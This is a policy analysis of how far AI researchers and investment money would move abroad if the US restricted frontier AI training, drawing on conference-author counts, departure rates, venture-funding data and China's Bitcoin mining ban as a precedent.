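Most published figures on leading AI researchers are based on the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the think tank MacroPolo launched in 2020. It uses the author lists of NeurIPS, one of the largest and most selective AI conferences. NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of submissions in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022, so MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats authors of accepted papers as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers.

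For each author, the tracker records origin (judged by the first degree), postgraduate training and current workplace. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes the career of Kaiming He, who took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate in Hong Kong, and now works at MIT and Google DeepMind. By these criteria, he counts as a Chinese-origin researcher in the US. But he wrote his most famous paper at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, and an analyst could count him as working in China at that point, based on the office, or in the US, based on the employer.

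In 2019, 59% of the 675 sampled authors worked at US institutions, 11% at Chinese institutions and 10% in Europe. By 2022 the US share had fallen to 42% and China's had risen to 28%.

MacroPolo closed in 2025, leaving a notice on its website that the site was now an archive and would carry no new work. However, a page at the same address, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, offers a "Version 3.0" with data from 2025. Both this page and the site's front page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, are unreliable. The tracker puts 59% of elite researchers in the US, which is the 2019 figure, and only 11% of China-educated researchers still working in China, while every other recent count puts that share at well over half. It also gives 38% as the share of top researchers trained in China, while the front page gives 47%.

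Two credible teams have repeated MacroPolo's exercise for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (March 2026) randomly sampled 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors and found that 37% worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) covered 10,280 authors and put 41% in China and 34% in the US. According to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, the Carnegie data came from career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the site that handles NeurIPS submissions. AI tools processed the histories and people checked the results.

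The table gives the HHI for each count. The first three ranges assume that no other country has more than 10% of the researchers. The 2025 range uses the shares of the next few countries, which come from 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean newspaper report with detailed results from the Carnegie count. The Economist figure uses its tally of lead authors in 47 countries.

| Count | US | China | HHI | Effective number of countries |
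|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, 2019 | 59% | 11% | 3,600–3,900 | 2.6–2.8 |
| MacroPolo, 2022 | 42% | 28% | 2,550–2,850 | 3.5–3.9 |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2022 | 46% | 27% | 2,850–3,090 | 3.2–3.5 |
| The Economist, 2025 | 32% | 37% | 2,460 | 4.1 |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2025 | 34% | 41% | 2,860–2,920 | 3.4–3.5 |

The Carnegie Endowment's figure for the US share of leading researchers in 2022 is four points higher than MacroPolo's, although both used the same conference. One possible reason is that Carnegie counted only authors whose full career history it could trace. The US share fell 8 points in three years if measured from MacroPolo's figure, or 12 if measured from Carnegie's. Either way, the effective number of countries is about twice as high for leading researchers as for AI compute, where it is below two. A US ban would cover 72% of the world's AI compute but only about a third of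 these researchers.

The US share fell mainly because other countries added researchers faster. NeurIPS accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number of authors working in the US more than doubled while their share fell by over 40%.

The countries that might host a relocated developer have few of these researchers. The Economist counted 1,810 lead authors in the US and 2,152 in China, but 244 in South Korea, 230 in Britain, 103 in France, 28 in the United Arab Emirates, 10 in Saudi Arabia and 2 in Norway. A developer that moved to Abu Dhabi would have to bring nearly its whole research team.

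### What the conference counts miss

Companies that train frontier models publish less of their research than they used to, so fewer of their staff appear in author lists. In 2022 Google had the most sampled authors of any institution, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025 Google had fallen to seventh, behind universities such as Peking, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST, and was the only company left in the top ten. Universities may have grown faster, but Google's research staff probably did not become less important to AI in those three years.

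Chinese researchers may have more reason to publish. According to The Economist, scientists at Chinese universities often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies' habit of releasing models openly may encourage them to publish too. Both effects raise China's share at NeurIPS above its share of people who do frontier work.

China's lead in AI researchers shrinks as the selection standard rises. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the US, a ratio of nearly four to one. Among NeurIPS authors, China's lead is about 1.2 to one. MacroPolo also tracked roughly the top 2% of researchers, and the US was still far ahead in that group in 2022. China has gained a lot of ground in the four years since, but the 2022 data suggest that the US lead lasts longest among the researchers a frontier developer would most want.

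NeurIPS papers provide little information about the engineers who run large clusters, because these engineers seldom have much to publish. They write the software that splits a model across thousands of chips, find the faulty chip that is corrupting a training run and decide how to restart the run. Their knowledge can be specific to one kind of hardware, as DeepSeek's failed attempt to switch to Huawei chips suggests.

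MacroPolo (2019) cautioned that a single conference is an incomplete measure of talent. Using the country of a researcher's first degree to determine origin adds smaller errors. For example, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who grew up in Sichuan and went to university at Princeton, counts as American.

### How many people do frontier work

Lists of contributors to individual models give a better idea of how many leading researchers there are than conference papers do. The Economist found 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing, design and leadership staff. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, counted 356 authors on the seven main papers that DeepSeek had published by April 2026. Only 31 of them appear on all seven.

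Perhaps 4,000 people in the world do frontier work, although the true number could easily be half or twice that. That is about a sixth of the 25,677 people who had papers at NeurIPS in 2025. The estimate assumes that the five American-owned frontier developers each have about as many people as the GPT-5 list, or roughly 2,400 in total, and that five Chinese developers the size of DeepSeek add about 1,800. The GPT-5 list includes people who did not work on the model itself, but OpenAI also has researchers who worked on other projects.

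Leading researchers live roughly where their companies have their main offices. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and Meta and much of Google's AI staff are a short drive south. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI and ByteDance are in Beijing. London is the main exception to the American developers' concentration in the Bay Area. Hundreds of frontier researchers already live there, which matters for a US restriction because they would not need to relocate, only to get access to enough compute.

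Many of the staff in California came from abroad. In the Carnegie count for 2025, 2,300 of the 3,514 researchers working in the US, or 65%, took their first degree in another country. About 36% took it in China. Only 118 of the 4,174 researchers working in China took their first degree abroad. A US restriction would therefore affect a workforce in which most people have ties to another country and have moved at least once.

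### How often established researchers leave

The best evidence on departures comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The original tracker's 2019 sample included 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions, and Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each of them worked six years later. Of the 100, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone to other countries.

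If the same proportion left every year, the yearly departure rate would be

1 − 0.87^(1/6) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3%

The rate for moves to China alone is about 1.7%. Because the sample has only 100 people, the overall rate of 2.3% a year could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.9%. Researchers who left and came back within the six years count as having stayed. At 2.3% a year, a group of 1,000 researchers would lose about 67 people in three years and half its members in about 30 years.

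These researchers had more reason to leave than most of their colleagues. From 2018 they faced long visa delays and accusations of espionage, and 42% of the Chinese university researchers in a 2021 survey felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Meanwhile, jobs at the forefront of AI became much easier to find in China. The departure rate for all researchers in the US would therefore probably be lower. However, 40 of the 87 who stayed are professors, whose jobs are unusually secure, and only 41 work for companies. None of them faced a ban on the work they wanted to do.

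The ten who went to China were influential for such a small group. Two founded companies, two took senior roles at technology giants and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are now among the strongest that anyone can download.

DeepSeek relied much less on returnees. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations the Hoover Institution study could establish, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The study had found 55.2% a year earlier, when it covered 223 authors and five papers. Among authors who had worked or studied abroad, 70.3% ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent five years or more in the US returned, and longer stays did not make authors less likely to return.

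The Hoover study and Sheehan and Zhuang's seem to conflict because they chose their people differently. Sheehan and Zhuang followed researchers in the US forward in time, whereas Johnston and Zegart, in the Hoover study, looked back at the careers of researchers credited on a Chinese company's papers. People who went to America and stayed there were unlikely to be in that sample, so the Hoover study's 70.3% figure does not show how likely a researcher in California is to leave. The study is better evidence on whether rivals could continue, because it shows that a strong Chinese developer can recruit most of its staff from people who never left China.

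### Stayers and newcomers

The share of Chinese NeurIPS authors who had returned to China after earning a graduate degree abroad rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to The Economist. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a Chinese doctoral student in Texas estimated that 70% of the AI researchers around him were staying and 30% were returning.

Sheehan and Zhuang's sample missed most of this change because it left out anyone who went home straight after a doctorate before 2019. The 28% is also a share of a whole group, not a yearly rate, so it isn't directly comparable with 2.3%. The most likely reading is that people with established careers in the US mostly stay, while a growing minority of recent graduates never start one there.

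More Chinese students also never go to the US. Among researchers who took a first degree in China, the share working there rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025, while the share working in the US fell from 32% to 21%. Chinese graduates still became a larger part of the American workforce, because China now produces so many more of them.

Direct figures on arrivals in the US are worse than the figures on who works there. Fortune (2026) reported, citing Stanford's AI Index, that the number of AI scholars moving to the US had dropped 89% since 2017. A Fudan University summary of the same index refers instead to a decline in net inflow (arrivals minus departures), which can fall much more sharply than arrivals. For example, if 1,000 people used to arrive each year and 500 left, a drop to 555 arrivals with departures unchanged would cut net inflow from 500 to 55, or by 89%, while arrivals fell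 by only about 45%.

Other sources suggest that the American advantage in recruiting has nearly disappeared. The data firm Zeki tracked about 800,000 AI workers in 115 countries, excluding China, and found that about as much top talent was leaving the US as arriving, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*. The US ranked eleventh for attracting AI talent, behind Luxembourg and the Emirates, in LinkedIn data reported by 유 (2026) in *인도는 AI 인재 키워서 뺏기고, 중동은 돈으로 샀다…"韓, ‘인재 수출국’ 전락*. Luxembourg's position suggests that the ranking adjusts for country size, and LinkedIn counts a far broader group than frontier researchers.

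The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the US and a net loss of 1,729 for China, but these figures count everyone who now works outside the country of their first degree, whenever they moved. A researcher who came to Stanford in 2009 adds one to the US gain. The finding that Chinese researchers in the US outnumber Americans in China by 30 to 1 also includes past moves, though some newspapers treated it as a comparison of moves made in 2025. Experts cited in IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) warn that the effects of recent US visa limits may not yet show up in the data, because many of the people counted chose the US years ago.

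A fall in arrivals shrinks the existing workforce slowly. With no newcomers and a departure rate of 2.3% a year, the US would still have 89% of its present researchers after five years. Its share of the world total would fall much faster, because other countries would keep training people. The effect would probably appear first in universities, where non-citizens earn nearly half of new American doctorates in AI-related fields, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025).

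### What slows a move

Visas slow movement both into and out of the US. The country has made it harder to hire foreign researchers, and the Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee for each new H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. This keeps newcomers out, but it also makes people already in the country reluctant to leave, since they may not get back in. A restriction on frontier training could reverse that second effect if it led to layoffs. H-1B workers who lose their jobs generally have 60 days to find another employer or leave, so layoffs at frontier developers would force some foreign staff out of the country.

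Family ties can also draw researchers home or keep them where they are. The returnees who spoke to The Economist said they went home partly to be near their families, and also for the strong job market and interesting work. Some of them still thought America had the better research environment. A researcher whose partner works and whose children go to school in San Francisco has the same kind of reason to stay there, and would probably find a move to Abu Dhabi harder to accept than a return to their home town.

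Much of a researcher's pay comes as shares that the company hands over in stages, and Chinese AI and chip firms have also begun giving their engineers shares to keep them. If a researcher is due $8 million in shares in four equal yearly parts and leaves after one year, she gives up $6 million. A new employer abroad can compensate her, but doing that for 300 people would cost $1.8 billion. A restriction could weaken this incentive to stay. If it halved the company's value, she would lose only $3 million by leaving, and if the whole company moved and she went with it, she would lose nothing.

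Much of what frontier staff know is hard to write down and is often spread across a team. One engineer may know why a particular network fails under load, while another knows which experiments the team tried two years ago and abandoned. In CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, predicts that elite researchers and founders will still be able to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers will find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. Developers also keep their training code and records of past experiments on their own machines, and anyone who took the code or records abroad would risk a trade-secrets case. A small group that leaves would have to rebuild much of this from memory.

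China directly restricts departures. It already required important AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too (cited in 정 (2026), *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*). New rules that took effect the same month let China stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules or endangered "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

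These travel limits would stop few people from leaving the US, but they may deter some Chinese researchers in the US from returning to China, because a senior job in Hangzhou could now mean giving up the freedom to travel. The US has no comparable system of travel approval for AI researchers.

### What speeds a move

A company with a foreign office can move staff there without asking them to change employer or give up their shares and colleagues. Google DeepMind could transfer staff from California to London much faster than a new company could recruit them there. The host country's visa rules still apply, but large employers usually have lawyers who handle such transfers routinely. Foreign offices also help rivals. A researcher can join ByteDance, a Chinese company, in San Jose or Seattle without leaving the US, and perhaps transfer to Beijing later.

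Chinese companies also recruit openly from American universities. ByteDance sponsored the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego, and Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had stands there. Yao Shunyu, a prominent OpenAI researcher, left for Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. The Chinese government has introduced a new visa for scientists, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), and one of its programmes offers returnees salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. That salary would tempt few people at American frontier developers, so the programme probably matters more for academics.

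Hiring a whole group partly solves the problem of shared knowledge. In 2025 Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure senior people from its rivals to a new laboratory, according to Magzter, and eight of the first 12 recruits had graduated from universities in mainland China. Meta showed that a rich buyer can assemble a strong team within months. But it hired mostly from companies in the same region, so its recruits could change employers without moving house or country. A buyer in the Gulf would also have to pay for the move, though some governments have gone further and invited whole companies to move.

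### Would a few hundred people be enough?

Some frontier developers began with very few people. xAI had 12 founding members, according to TMTPost's *Behind the U.S.-China AI Race*, and released Grok 3 less than two years after the company launched. DeepSeek's core of 31 people has stayed together through seven papers. These examples suggest that a developer doesn't need thousands of researchers to compete.

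The founders of xAI had help training Grok 3. They set up in the Bay Area, where they could hire experienced engineers from a dozen other companies, and used American contractors to build their cluster in Tennessee. DeepSeek's core team could draw on more than 300 other authors and the world's largest supply of AI graduates. A team of 12 in Riyadh or Oslo would have almost nobody to hire locally, so it would have to bring the next few hundred people too.

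Three hundred people, with the right mix of researchers and cluster engineers, would probably be enough to start a serious frontier programme abroad. That is about an eighth of the roughly 2,400 people at the American developers. At the usual departure rate, those developers would lose about 55 people a year to foreign employers, so 300 departures would take more than five years and be spread among many employers. To hire 300 within a year, a new developer would have to attract more than five times the normal yearly flow.

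A US ban on building frontier models could lead researchers to leave, because it would remove their main professional reason to stay. Those who care most about building such models would be the first to look abroad. If the Carnegie sample is representative, roughly 3,100 NeurIPS authors in the US have a first degree from China, so if one in ten left, more than 300 people would go. Most of the 3,100 do not work on frontier models, however, and many would stay to work on smaller models or serve customers, if the ban allowed it. Rules that let AI companies remain profitable would keep more of the researchers who own shares in them in the US.

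Even if 300 people left in the first year, the cluster would determine how fast a new developer could progress. A researcher can resign, get a visa and start work abroad within perhaps three to nine months, but the first phase of Stargate UAE is not due to run until early 2028. Until then, the team would have nowhere to train a model at the scale it had left behind, though it could need fewer people as AI does more of the research.

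A rival that already has a cluster would gain sooner. If 30 experienced people joined Alibaba or Moonshot, they could put their knowledge of what worked at American developers to use within weeks, on chips that are already running. Chinese developers have plenty of capable researchers, so the new arrivals would mainly save them time on problems that American developers had already solved. The time saved is hard to estimate, and it would shrink as the newcomers' knowledge went out of date. Thirty is about half the number of people who would leave the American developers in an ordinary year at Sheehan and Zhuang's rate, so this could happen without a mass departure.

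## Where the money comes from and where it is spent

A one-gigawatt data centre abroad would cost a relocating developer about $40 billion. Frontier AI is funded in four ways: investors buy shares in private companies (venture funding), hyperscalers spend their own income on data centres, companies borrow or sell shares to the public, and governments contribute. Adding the four totals would count some dollars twice. For example, if OpenAI uses an investor's money to pay rent to Oracle, and Oracle uses that rent to buy chips, the same dollar appears as both venture funding and Oracle's spending.

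### Venture funding

Start-ups raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $440 billion they raised in all of 2025, according to data from the funding database Crunchbase in Riley (2026), *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half as AI boom accelerates*. The accounting firm KPMG, which uses the PitchBook database, has higher figures. Its *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) gives $332.9 billion for the first quarter and $227.4 billion for the second. KPMG later counted $170.9 billion for the third, which brings the nine-month total to about $731 billion.

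A third database, CB Insights, recorded $698.3 billion of venture funding in the same nine months, $495.5 billion of it for AI companies, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). OpenAI raised $132 billion of this and Anthropic $95 billion, together about a third of all venture funding and 46% of the AI total. The number of deals fell by 18%. The databases define venture funding loosely. For example, CB Insights' list of Europe's largest rounds in the third quarter includes one for Liverpool Football Club.

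American companies received $515.8 billion through September, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). That is about 71% of KPMG's world total. AI companies received 82.7% of the American total, or about $427 billion. That would be 86% of CB Insights' world total for AI, but this comparison mixes two databases.

Detailed national figures for AI alone run only to the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI that year at $344.7 billion, of which American companies received $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* uses a narrower count of venture capital, in which American companies received $194 billion of $258.7 billion, or 75%, while the European Union received 6% and China and Britain 5% each. The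 two sources differ most on Britain, which received $13.8 billion by the OECD's count and $5.9 billion by Stanford HAI's. Three deals made up about half of the OECD's British figure.

### How much a few rounds matter

A country's share of venture funding can depend on a handful of deals. American companies raised over $267 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to AltAssets (2026), and $144.9 billion in the second, according to KPMG. The US therefore had about 74% of the world total for the half-year, while China had 10% and Britain 3%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which measures concentration, was about 5,500, close to the figure for AI compute.

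OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $238 billion of that money in four rounds. Without those rounds, the US share falls to 54%, China's rises to 18%, and the HHI drops to about 3,300. This comparison slightly favors China because it keeps that country's largest rounds. Also removing the $14.9 billion that DeepSeek, ByteDance, StepFun and Moonshot AI raised in the second quarter brings the US share to 57%.

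| Count | US | China | HHI | Effective number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, private AI investment, 2025 | 83% | 4% | 6,900 | 1.4 |
| OECD, AI venture capital by recipient, 2025 | 75% | 5% | 5,700 | 1.8 |
| OECD, AI venture capital by investor, 2025 | 56% | 8% | 3,300 | 3.0 |
| KPMG, all venture funding, first half of 2026 | 74% | 10% | 5,500 | 1.8 |
| The same without OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 54% | 18% | 3,300 | 3.0 |

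The American share fell from 80% in the first quarter to 64% in the second and roughly 61% in the third. The decline comes mostly from the timing of the largest rounds rather than from capital leaving the country. Without the three developers, the share was about 59%, then 49%, then 58%. Large rounds also affect the Chinese figures. Venture funding in China rose from $22.5 billion to $35.1 billion between the first two quarters, and the four big Chinese rounds totaled more than the whole increase.

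### The hyperscalers' own spending

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of US GDP. The researchers expect companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. At least two-thirds of the world's spending would therefore come from a few American companies. That share alone gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 4,500 when spending is grouped by the spender's home country.

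These companies spend some of the money abroad. Stanford HAI lists several plans from 2025, including $17.5 billion from Microsoft for India, $6.4 billion from Google for Germany, a $5 billion deal between Amazon's cloud business and the Saudi company Humain, and more than $35 billion from Amazon for India by 2030, some of it for logistics. Together these come to about $64 billion over several years, less than a tenth of what the largest companies are spending in 2026 alone. The list leaves out other foreign projects, but the American ones are bigger. Google plans to spend $40 billion in Texas by 2027.

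GDP statistics count investment where it takes place, whoever pays for it. Epoch AI found that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking equipment reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier level and equal to roughly $470 billion a year. This is lower than $670 billion partly because spending was still rising and partly because the companies spend some of their money abroad, but it is consistent with most of the building being in the US.

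### Debt and public share sales

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses bring in. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed that cash in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies can keep building at the same pace only by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on savings.

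Debt is the hardest of the four kinds of money to total or to assign to a country. A hyperscaler usually borrows for its whole business, so its bonds do not show how much went to AI. The borrower's country is fairly clear, and most of the companies that need such large loans for AI are American. The lenders' countries are harder to identify, because a Japanese pension fund, for example, can buy the bonds from a dealer in London.

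Share sales are easier to locate. SpaceX, which had bought xAI for $250 billion earlier in the year, raised $85.7 billion in June when it listed on the Nasdaq in New York, the largest initial public offering in history, according to KPMG. Only part of that money will go to AI, because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. The chipmaker Cerebras had raised $5.5 billion on the Nasdaq in May. By Stanford HAI's figures, public offerings and purchases of minority stakes in AI companies totaled only about $23 billion worldwide in 2025.

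OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidential papers with the US securities regulator in the second quarter, the usual step before a listing. KPMG estimates that venture-backed companies worth $1.9 trillion listed or were bought worldwide that quarter, and that American companies accounted for $1.8 trillion of the total. SpaceX alone probably accounts for most of that, but few markets outside the United States are deep enough for investors hoping to sell shares in a very large AI company.

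### State money

Venture databases leave out much of what governments spend, so they understate China's AI spending. Stanford HAI reports that Chinese guidance funds, which the state sets up to earn a return and promote its industrial priorities, invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors put $131.8 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2013 and 2025. Stanford HAI also reports that the US government spent only about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024.

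American AI companies have received 5.7 times as much private money as Chinese ones since 2013. Adding state money lowers the ratio to about 2.5. The comparison is rough because the periods do not match and the private figures may already include some of the guidance funds' money. It is also a poor guide to 2026, although China announced a new $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other technologies in March 2025.

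Gulf governments mostly invest through sovereign wealth funds, which buy shares as private investors do. Their money therefore appears in the venture figures, if the database records who the investors were.

### One round from Tokyo to Texas

OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion. The Japanese investment company SoftBank led the round, according to the data site NeuronFeed, and American investors including Microsoft joined it. A database that assigns funding by company headquarters counts the whole sum toward the totals for the United States and California.

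OpenAI spends much of its money on compute. Its compute cost $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's report. Its budget for 2026 was about $50 billion, and at that rate the entire funding round would have lasted less than ten months. In September 2025, OpenAI also agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over five years, starting in 2027, for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity in the Stargate programme.

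Stargate's founding partners were OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. NeuronFeed lists new sites in Texas, New Mexico and Ohio. Japanese and Emirati money pays for these American buildings, but most of each site's cost is the machines inside. Nvidia, in California, keeps part of that money and passes part on to TSMC in Taiwan and the memory makers in South Korea.

Similarly, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC took part in Anthropic's $13 billion round of September 2025, as did the Qatar Investment Authority. Anthropic trains and runs its models largely on rented American clusters.

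AI companies can spend money far from their headquarters. Stanford HAI records $218 billion of private AI investment in California in 2025, more than three-quarters of the national total. It records $86 million in Indiana, where Amazon has its $35 billion New Carlisle campus, and $17 million in Louisiana, where Meta is building its Holly Ridge site.

Databases locate companies by headquarters because it is the one location that is nearly always public. Companies that announce a funding round give the amount but seldom say where they will spend it. They may not know yet, since investors usually finance the company as a whole and not a particular building. Data on where investors are based is less complete. The OECD could not identify an investor's country for about $36 billion of the AI venture capital invested in 2025.

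Of the rest, American investors supplied $124 billion worldwide, or 56%, while American companies received $194 billion. Even if American investors had put all their money into American companies and also supplied the $36 billion from unidentified investors, foreign investors would still have provided $34 billion, or 18% of what American companies received. The true share is probably higher, because some American money went abroad.

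The OECD credits investment crudely, dividing each deal equally among the investors' countries, whatever each investor paid. If the OpenAI round had only Japanese and American investors, each country would be credited with $20 billion. That would put Japan ahead of China's $17.2 billion, but the OECD names Britain, China and the EU as the largest sources after the US. The database may have recorded the round in instalments or without its investors. It may also have treated SoftBank's Vision Fund, whose managers work in London, as British, which would help explain why British investors appear to have supplied $20.7 billion.

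### When money becomes hard to move

Investors who have not committed their money can change their plans within weeks. Anthropic raised more than $95 billion in two rounds during the first half of 2026, and DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in June in its first outside round. Venture funds collected $98.8 billion from their backers in that half-year, according to KPMG, and 19 large funds took more than half of it. A fund's agreement with its backers may limit it to certain regions or industries, but much of this money could go to a company in Paris or Abu Dhabi as easily as to one in San Francisco.

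Before construction of a data centre starts, nearly all the money for it can still be moved elsewhere. Construction ties up the quarter that pays for the building, cooling and power supply. The rest pays for servers and networking equipment, which the buyer can send abroad until workers install them, if export rules allow it. As much as three-quarters of the money for a half-finished American site could therefore still leave the country.

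Long-term contracts commit money years before anyone spends it. OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, so the $132 billion that OpenAI raised in the first nine months of 2026 would cover little more than two years of payments. If the US banned frontier training, OpenAI would probably still owe Oracle the rent unless the contract or the new law released it. It could use the capacity to serve customers if the ban allowed that, but it would also have to finance a foreign cluster to continue frontier training.

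Announcements often include money that nobody has committed. The Stargate partners said they would invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in the US by 2029, but NeuronFeed describes only the first $100 billion as committed for immediate use. The other $400 billion was planned, so a restriction could divert it without anyone abandoning a building.

Shareholders can't take back what they have already invested, but they can sell their shares, sometimes at a heavy loss. In 2026, shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 sold privately at a 59% discount (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*). A ban that frightened investors would lower the price of a developer's shares and make it harder to raise more money, but the developer would keep the cash it had already received and could try to spend it abroad.

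It is less certain whether a relocated developer could find new backers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May would pay for a one-gigawatt site abroad with $25 billion left over. But its investors were paying for a company that could train and sell its models in the US, and they might offer far less for one that had to start again elsewhere.

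Local investors could not fill the gap in most host countries. All European start-ups together raised $31.5 billion in the third quarter, according to CB Insights. That was the most since mid-2022, but less than the cost of a single one-gigawatt site. The largest round, Mistral's $3.5 billion, would pay for less than a tenth of such a site. A developer in Europe would therefore need American, Japanese or Gulf investors, a hyperscaler willing to build for it, or a government prepared to spend tens of billions.

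The Gulf states have money to invest in AI, but war could disrupt the supply. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, through which the Gulf states export much of their oil and gas, probably would not derail the growth of compute, but could slow the building of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. An American developer that lost Gulf investors could turn to others, but one that had moved to Abu Dhabi might depend on the region for both its site and its funding, and a war would threaten both at once.

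### What ties investors to a country

Investors in private companies want to sell their shares eventually, and the largest buyers are in the American stock market. A developer that moved its head office abroad could still list in New York, as many foreign companies do. But it would have to follow American disclosure rules, and American regulators could fine it or suspend trading in its shares. SpaceX would have to explain a move to its public shareholders, while a private developer would need to persuade only a small group of large investors.

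Investors' legal rights are tied to a particular company. Investors in American start-ups usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to be paid before the founders if the company is sold, and they rely on American courts, often Delaware's, to enforce those rights. If the founders of a developer resigned and started a new company in Abu Dhabi, the old investors would own a company without its leaders. They could sue, and they would be unlikely to fund the same team again unless the price was very low. They would have much less reason to object if the whole company moved and their shares kept the same rights.

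In early 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year, Anthropic's at $19 billion and Mistral's at $400 million, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. A developer could move abroad without losing its customers, because they can use a model that runs in another country. But if the US also banned the sale of models trained abroad, the developer would lose its American customers, and few investors would pay today's prices for OpenAI without the income from them.

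Governments can also limit where their investors put money. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from financing some Chinese companies that develop advanced AI, chips or quantum computers, and required them to report investments in others. The rules are aimed at China, so an American fund can still back a laboratory in Paris or Abu Dhabi. To stop that, the US would need new rules or the emergency powers over financial transactions that Redwood Research's essay described. Neither would bind SoftBank or a Gulf sovereign fund investing its own money outside the US.

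## What moved when governments imposed restrictions

No government has yet banned frontier training, so nobody has seen how developers would respond to a ban. The nearest evidence comes from restrictions on other kinds of computing and on AI companies. Of these, only China's ban on Bitcoin mining caused a large movement of computing hardware that was already running.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

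Bitcoin miners run machines that guess numbers, and the first to guess correctly earns new coins. The machines' combined speed, called the hash rate, is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses. In June 2021 Chinese authorities ordered miners to shut down, and in September they outlawed all cryptocurrency business.

Researchers at Cambridge University map the Bitcoin mining industry using the internet addresses of miners in cooperating mining pools, groups that share their winnings. Cambridge Judge Business School reported that China's share of the world hash rate was already falling before the crackdown, from about 76% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. The world total then dropped by 38% in June 2021 and rose by about 20% from that low by August. By January 2022, the US had 37.84% of the world hash rate, according to Cambridge Judge Business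 School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

The table converts these shares into hashrates. The world totals for August and January are calculated from Cambridge's figures for Canada, as quoted by NewsBTC. Canada had 11.54 EH/s in August, 9.55% of the world total, and 12.15 EH/s in January, 6.48% of the total. The total before the ban is a rougher estimate, worked back from the June drop and the summer's recovery.

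| Hash rate (EH/s) | Before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | About 160 | 121 | 188 |
| China | 74 (46%) | 0 (0%) | 40 (21%) |
| United States | 27 (17%) | 43 (35%) | 71 (38%) |
| All other countries | 59 (37%) | 78 (65%) | 77 (41%) |

The US share doubled in four months, mostly because the worldwide total shrank. If every Chinese machine had stopped and no other country had added any, the US share would still have risen from 17% to 31%.

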